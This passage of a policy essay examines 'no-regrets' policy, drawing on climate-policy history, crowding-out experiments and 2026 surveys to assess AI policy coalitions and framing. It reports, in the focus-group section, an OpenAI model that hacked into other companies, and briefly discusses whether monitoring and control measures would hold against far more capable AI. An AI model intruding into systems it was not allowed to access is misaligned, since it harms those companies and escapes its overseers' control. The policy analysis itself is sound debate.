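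One country's record cannot show what would have happened without the label. The Senate might have rejected even a voluntary treaty in 1992, or Congress might have debated binding limits sooner because it had no cheap alternative. The evidence slightly favours the view that binding limits would have failed anyway, because the Senate defeated proposals for a purely domestic limit on emissions in 2003, by 43 votes to 55, and in 2005, by 38 to 60. The 95 to 0 vote is hard to interpret, because a senator could have supported the resolution out of concern about cost, China or both.

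### The same words for deregulation

In July 2000 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published its own no-regrets climate policy. Adler, Crews and colleagues (2000), in *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, wanted the government to:

- remove regulations that hold back energy-saving technology
- end energy subsidies
- deregulate electricity markets
- deregulate transport, for example by letting airlines choose their own routes, which they thought could cut the energy used per flight by up to 17 per cent

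They argued that these reforms would be worth making even if climate change posed no threat, and that emission controls were insurance with too high a premium. They admitted that the reforms might not reduce total emissions significantly, although emissions per unit of output would fall.

This fits the climate definition, because Adler and colleagues believed that the reforms would pay for themselves. But a measure can meet that definition while doing almost nothing about climate change, and it could even make climate change worse if cheaper flights and electricity led people to use more of them.

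Meadows and Adler proposed almost opposite programmes, and each claimed that theirs was worth adopting whatever happened to the climate. Because they left climate benefits out of the calculation, they did not need to agree on a forecast, but they still disagreed about whether economic growth and government regulation were good for society. The no-regrets definition therefore settles an argument only between people who already agree about a measure's non-climate benefits.

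### Whether cheap measures weaken support for costly ones

Another worry about no-regrets policy is that offering people a cheap measure will make them see less need for a costly one, an effect researchers call crowding-out. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and two colleagues (2023) argue that policies aimed at individuals compete for limited attention with policies that change the whole system. Two of the four had already run the best-known test of crowding-out with another researcher, in six experiments published in 2019.

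The respondents, nearly all recruited online, read about two ways to cut carbon emissions: a tax of $40 a ton and a "green default", a rule that electricity companies must enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opt out. They then imagined that they were policymakers. In the early experiments, some could adopt only the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither. In the later ones, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied between respondents.

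| Experiment | Respondents | Support for the tax, alone or considered first | Support for the tax with the default on offer or considered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the basic version | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as costly | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Repeat with the tax described as costly | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
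| Order varied, as the baseline for a test of extra information | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax was 8 to 19 points lower in every comparison, although three of the seven differences could be due to chance. The graduates are particularly relevant because more than half of the school's respondents had worked in jobs that influenced public policy.

In one experiment, support for the carbon tax was 44 per cent whether or not people could also choose an unrelated default that enrolled workers in a pension plan. This suggests that people saw the green default as a substitute for the tax and were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. On average they rated the green default at least as effective as the tax, which it is not. Support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 per cent when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve, and by about as much when they told people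 that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Neither explanation made the default less popular.

These were hypothetical choices, and real legislation involves much longer arguments. Hagmann and colleagues came closer to real behaviour in two further experiments, with 1,800 people, on climate change, retirement savings and public health. People who had read about measures aimed at individuals were more likely to propose similar measures and to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that campaigns for systemic reform.

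Voluntary action by companies, which is closer to what the US government encouraged in the 1990s, can have a similar effect. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, and then described voluntary steps that companies might take. Fairly modest steps made all three groups less keen on strict rules, especially when every company in the industry took part.

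In simulations based on the experiments, Malhotra (2019) found that supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when the whole industry took a weak step, such as using 30 per cent recycled plastic, and 4 per cent when the whole industry took a strong step. Most of the political effect therefore came from getting every company to join, even when the companies did little.

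Other researchers have found no crowding-out. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, presented people in Iran and Australia with different mixtures of individual and systemic climate policies. The mixture made no significant difference to their support for government action or to how much responsibility they thought governments had. The researchers suggest that Americans may be more inclined to see the two kinds of policy as rivals. They also note that *Costly Distractions* asked participants to propose their own policies, which may have prompted them to repeat what they had just read.

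The two sets of results do not clearly contradict each other. Ghasemi and colleagues measured general attitudes, while the 2019 experiments asked people to choose between particular policies. With only about 100 to 200 people in each group, the Iranian and Australian studies could also have missed a small effect. Crowding-out seems most likely when the cheap measure looks like a substitute for the costly one and nobody explains how much less it does. For this reason, Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate*, recommends presenting small steps as part of a larger goal.

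### What carries over to AI

AI policy faces the same problem with forecasts. A list of AI measures that each pay for themselves is not tied to the pace of AI development, just as Green Lights was not tied to the growth of the American economy. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, as the Clinton administration underestimated emissions, so a list that looks adequate today could soon be too small. AI policy also lacks legal powers, as climate policy did, and AISI discovered this when it lost access to new models.

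Efficient lighting was meant to reduce the cause of climate change, but cyber defence, biosurveillance and grid resilience mostly protect people from harm that AI or something else might cause. These measures are closer to disaster preparedness, which the IPCC also recommended in 1990. Restart drills for power stations would still be useful if governments never limited AI, so such measures could succeed even if AI policy as a whole failed. But that failure might be harder to notice, because no figure tracks the danger from AI in the way that the annual US emissions count let anyone check progress against the goal.

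Public funding also matters more for AI than it did for climate. Companies that installed better lighting saved on their own electricity bills, so some would install it with little public money. A pathogen-warning network saves lives across the country but earns its operators nothing, so it closes if Congress stops paying for it.

There may also be less time to correct mistakes with AI than there was with climate change. The Clinton administration took four years to publish a forecast showing that its plan would miss its target by a wide margin. If a government adopted a no-regrets plan for AI today and the plan was too weak, at that pace the government would not find out until the end of 2030, a year after transformative AI arrives in the early world.

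None of the crowding-out experiments concerned AI, but the pension default suggests that how a government presents a measure could matter. Voters who hear about sewage testing as protection against pandemics may not connect it with AI regulation. If ministers announce the same programme as their answer to dangerous AI, it could look like a substitute for regulation and weaken support for it. Ministers who present it that way should say which dangers the programme does not address. Similar openness about the green default raised support for the carbon tax without reducing support for the default.

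## How the no-regrets label affects coalitions on AI

In climate policy, the no-regrets approach helped win votes for a voluntary treaty but not for binding limits. The best evidence that the approach can unite people on AI comes from two groups of writers who disagree about how fast the technology will change the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform society within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect its effects to build up gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did, because organisations take years to change how they work. In November 2025 the two groups published a list of policies they all support.

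### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025 a member of each group had attended a two-day workshop that looked for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted what became Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and the others revised it until it represented their views. On policy, they all think that:

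- research on alignment is worth paying for, but nobody should rely on it as the only defence
- no current AI system should control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions
- developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, with independent auditors to check the models and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers
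- governments need technical experts who can follow AI development and evaluate models
- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks
- rapid, secret progress inside one AI company would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it

They describe these policies as sensible in any possible future, which is a looser standard than the climate definition of no-regrets. They don't estimate the policies' costs, and a law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies would have little value if AI stopped mattering. People with opposite forecasts can evidently want the same measures, but those measures may not pay for themselves.

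The remaining disagreements are mostly about AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will build such a system in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world. Kokotajlo's group expects companies to build one by automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect monitoring, auditing and similar controls to keep AI manageable. Kokotajlo's group thinks these controls will fail as AI becomes much more capable than people, so alignment has to succeed.

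One of their shared forecasts already looks wrong. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029, but in August 2026 Fist and colleagues wrote that AI regularly makes impressive breakthroughs in mathematics. Kokotajlo's group has also moved its forecast dates earlier. The policy agreement should still hold, since both groups said the policies made sense on any timeline. But it was easier to reach while both expected the next few years to be fairly ordinary.

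In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs. They think even the easy measures will be very hard to achieve, and they see little hope for the radical ones if the two sides cannot achieve the easy ones.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor had used the label themselves before the joint essay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they described three kinds of policy as "no regret":

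- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to make good policy, including technical expertise in government, research on AI risks and international cooperation
- specific protections, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower laws and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence

They left out some policies they favour. Open-weight models, wide access to AI for defenders and competition between regulators would help if AI develops gradually, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Few others who use the label apply it this strictly to policies they favour. The Institute for Progress, for example, kept data centres and power supply on its low-regret list although both could speed up AI development.

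They oppose drastic measures partly because they think nobody can estimate p, the probability of an AI catastrophe in the formula S + pA − C. They see no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate it from. They also think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Spending on defences restricts almost nobody, so a government can justify it without agreement on p.

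In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan added practical objections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting closed models would gain only a few months. To gain more time, a government would also have to restrict open models, license new releases and perhaps stop researchers from moving abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

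They are open to some restrictions, regarding chip export controls as a modest measure and thinking that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They are most optimistic about cyber defence, because programs that far outpace people at finding software flaws have been freely available for years and have mostly helped defenders. This is a good precedent for web browsers but a worse one for power companies and hospitals, which install fixes much more slowly.

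Kokotajlo's group had answered the original essay in the summer of 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They agree that controls such as monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, because these give people time to find something better. They doubt that controls would hold against AI much more capable than its operators. A good password stops an ordinary criminal but not a determined intelligence service, so spy agencies also check that their own staff are not working for the enemy. Kokotajlo's group sees alignment as the equivalent check for AI.

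Kokotajlo's group also objects to setting aside risks that nobody can measure. In early March 2020, many people treated a global coronavirus pandemic as too speculative to prepare for, although the virus was spreading fast and had already escaped containment. The group argues that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety. They add that skilled forecasters' estimates of the annual risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed tenfold, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat that risk as real.

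Kokotajlo's group nevertheless describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Both sides would adopt every measure that involves no trade-off. When there is a trade-off, Narayanan and Kapoor would worry less about extinction, while Kokotajlo's group would allow for the possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has faced. Deciding whether to block a dangerous open-weight model involves such a trade-off. A no-regrets list doesn't help with that decision, because it leaves out everything that requires a trade-off.

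### Framings that bring in other allies

People who care more about economic rivalry than about safety may prefer the argument in Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, July 2026) that resilience is a source of national advantage. Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly, no matter how good the safety devices are. He expects that adding AI agents to such systems will produce a steady stream of accidents. He therefore argues that countries should compete for the largest net benefit, meaning AI's gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

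Suppose that two countries each gain 10 a year from advanced AI, in invented units, and one gets it three years before the other. If the leader loses 6 a year to accidents and attacks while the follower loses only 3, the leader nets 4 a year and the follower 7. The follower's total catches up seven years after the leader's start, and then pulls ahead. A politician who wants to beat China could support hospital backups and incident reporting on these grounds without worrying about AI takeover.

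Jackson's argument still depends on a forecast of how much damage AI will do, though not of when transformative AI will arrive. He expects resilience to matter most if AI accidents are severe and spread between systems. In milder futures, resilience would mostly protect profit margins. His argument supports measures that limit damage from AI systems more than it supports sewage testing or protecting power plants from frost.

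Fist and colleagues built their coalition differently, by offering something to each group. Their recommendations cover seven areas, from transparency and verification to competition with China. People worried about losing control of AI get incident reports, opponents of China get chip controls, and AI companies get easier construction of data centres. Fist and colleagues define the "pacing" that AI company employees had called for as setting danger thresholds in advance and, if AI crosses one, encouraging companies to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI.

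Congress could adopt only part of such a package, such as tighter chip controls, and ignore the research on verification that a later agreement with China would need. Some items are also unpopular outside the coalition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans oppose building new data centres in their area and 21 per cent support it.

The choice of argument also shifts support slightly between the parties. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, recruited from online panels.

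| Measure | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 72% | 61% |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 65% | 56% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | 71% | 65% |
| Government-led safety standards | 61% | 67% |
| Coordination with allies on standards | 49% | 55% |

Arguing for a policy on security grounds wins some Republican support, but it can also change who runs the policy. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials moving control over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies and considering restrictions on open-source AI. He writes that people who distrust those agencies find the likely interventions almost as appalling as the dangers. They probably include many who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor.

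### What the label can hide, and whom it suits

A critic of Anthropic attacked Clark's "no regret" list the day he published it in March 2025. The critic contrasted Clark's worry that strict security and testing would be annoying with talk by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that everyone would die. The critic argued that if many Anthropic employees feared a catastrophe, the company should be explaining their reasons to policymakers instead of warning about the burdens of regulation.

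Another participant replied that Clark seemed to be arguing for taking the more drastic actions more seriously. That is the fairer reading, since Clark doubted that his list would be enough. But the criticism does apply to the no-regrets label, because an official who saw only the four items on the list would not know that Clark thought powerful AI would probably arrive within one presidential term.

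Clark reasonably fears that people lose their audience when their warnings fail, but this applies more to confident predictions than to honest probability estimates. An adviser who gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, as Ord does, is not proved wrong if it doesn't arrive by then. Winter and Bullock also state their premises at the outset, so readers who disagree can see which measures to discount.

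Some campaigners have also done well without softening their message. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The essay still recommends opening with nearer harms when addressing the public, arguing that a story in which everybody dies leaves people feeling powerless.

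Another objection is that easy measures take the place of hard ones, as they may have done in climate policy. A remark in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from June, is not evidence against spending on resilience, though it seems to support this objection. Amodei writes that the measures safety advocates had concentrated on "are not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. He was referring to transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's effects on jobs, not to hospital security, disease detection or the power grid.

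Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have added paperwork and missed the real risks, while transparency laws would produce evidence for better rules later. He now thinks the dangers are clear, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding software flaws. He wants a regulator like the one that certifies aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block or withdraw a model that fails.

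Anthropic moved from modest proposals to a demanding one in a little over a year, which is evidence that easy measures don't always replace hard ones. The shift also shows the drawback of waiting. Amodei worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology, and for part of that time his own company was asking for little more than disclosure.

Critics also suspect that the label benefits AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan say one advantage of resilience is that it imposes no costs on these companies. To a critic, this sounds like a subsidy, because taxpayers and hospitals pay to protect themselves from dangers the companies helped create. Clark's list would also have given the companies more chips and electricity, and it included investment in their security.

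Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing is evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion, since the testing would burden Anthropic too. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because large companies can bear compliance costs that small rivals cannot. Taxing AI companies to pay for part of the defences would answer the suspicion more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor already suggest such taxes to support journalism and the arts, and a government could spend the same revenue on software updates at rural hospitals.

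### What experiments on framing have found

Some people prefer calm language because they fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI destroying humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms such as bias and job losses. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect did not appear in a larger follow-up.

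People who hear about catastrophe apparently go on caring about nearer problems, which weakens one reason for using a reassuring label. But the published results are about worry, and a worried person may still oppose a particular policy.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to see which ones move people to act. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether the extinction messages would have moved people on their own. The messages covered six themes,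 none of which was about preparation or resilience.

A no-regrets label might reduce support for regulating AI if voters take it to mean that nothing alarming is happening. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's effects on the environment as either good or bad to 2,142 Americans. The positive version lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. The comparison is loose because a no-regrets label does not praise AI.

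The AI Policy Institute's survey includes a comparison closer to the climate experiments on crowding-out. When respondents had to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no special rules for AI, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules, 38 per cent did, a fall of 19 points, which is as large as the biggest drop in support for the carbon tax. Part of the fall comes from the question's format, because respondents could choose only one option, whereas many of those in the climate experiments could support both policies. The fall in support for a ban is also not a loss if the safety rules work.

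The most relevant evidence for the no-regrets idea comes from focus groups. For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), researchers played messages to conservative and liberal men and women in July and August, and recorded their reactions. In the July round, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe:

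- government testing of AI systems
- compulsory incident reports
- a way to switch AI off in a crisis
- stronger chip export controls
- freedom for states to pass their own AI laws
- more local say over data centres

Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" as an idea than of the specific measures. This suggests that naming the measure could win more support than attaching a label to it.

The July script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the OpenAI model that had hacked into other companies, and both liberals and conservatives began to take the future dangers seriously. Engagious designed the messages to persuade, and the groups were small, so a larger trial with random assignment might find a smaller effect.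 Still, the result supports Clark's point about credibility in one respect, because evidence of real harm persuaded people whom predictions had not.

No published experiment seems to have tested the words "no-regrets" or "low-regret" on an AI policy. A simple test would randomly assign people to three groups and describe the same programme, such as security upgrades for hospitals, to one group as a no-regrets measure, to another as protection from dangerous AI, and to the third with no label. Researchers would then ask everyone whether they support a binding rule, such as compulsory testing before release. Reliably detecting a fall in support from 60 to 50 per cent would take about 400 people in each group, and a survey of that size is cheap by the standards of political polling.

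### Which measures won votes or money in 2026

By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and transparency. They blame the way American government works. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act, and any of them can delay it. But a president acting alone can restrict AI companies, and the restriction feels fair because the burden falls on those who create the risk.

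Results since then have depended more on the type of measure than on how few regrets it would bring.

| Measure | Position in 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | The last senator who had to agree to a ban on Blackwell sales did so on 3 December | Hedge |
| Transparency rules for AI companies | Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and bills in Congress | Low-regret |
| Government testing of AI models | Britain promised AISI £120 million in October, and a House committee approved a bill on CAISI in June | Low-regret if small, hedge if large |
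| Pathogen detection in the United States | The President requested another $45 million for Biothreat Radar, while the sewage network ran on leftover funds in May | No-regrets |

The chip ban, a bet on transformative AI arriving early, was the measure in the table that had advanced furthest in Washington after the White House accord on AI in September and the midterm elections in November. Its supporters could appeal to rivalry with China, which persuades people whether or not they agree about AI risk. Sewage testing has a better case on costs and benefits, but its supporters have no comparable rivalry to appeal to. The new Congress does not sit until January, so the elections have not yet changed who votes on these measures.

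Public opinion does not explain the pattern. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, respondents chose rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate support, but even a much smaller figure would mean voters accept measures far more drastic than anything on a no-regrets list.

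Voters do not seem to care enough about AI to insist on no-regrets measures. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They argue that when the public ranks an issue low, politicians and organised interests mostly decide what happens. If so, the label mainly affects a few hundred officials, legislators and lobbyists, and experiments on voters would miss much of its effect. Whether a measure is called no-regrets may matter less to these people than whether some agency or company will fight for its budget every year.
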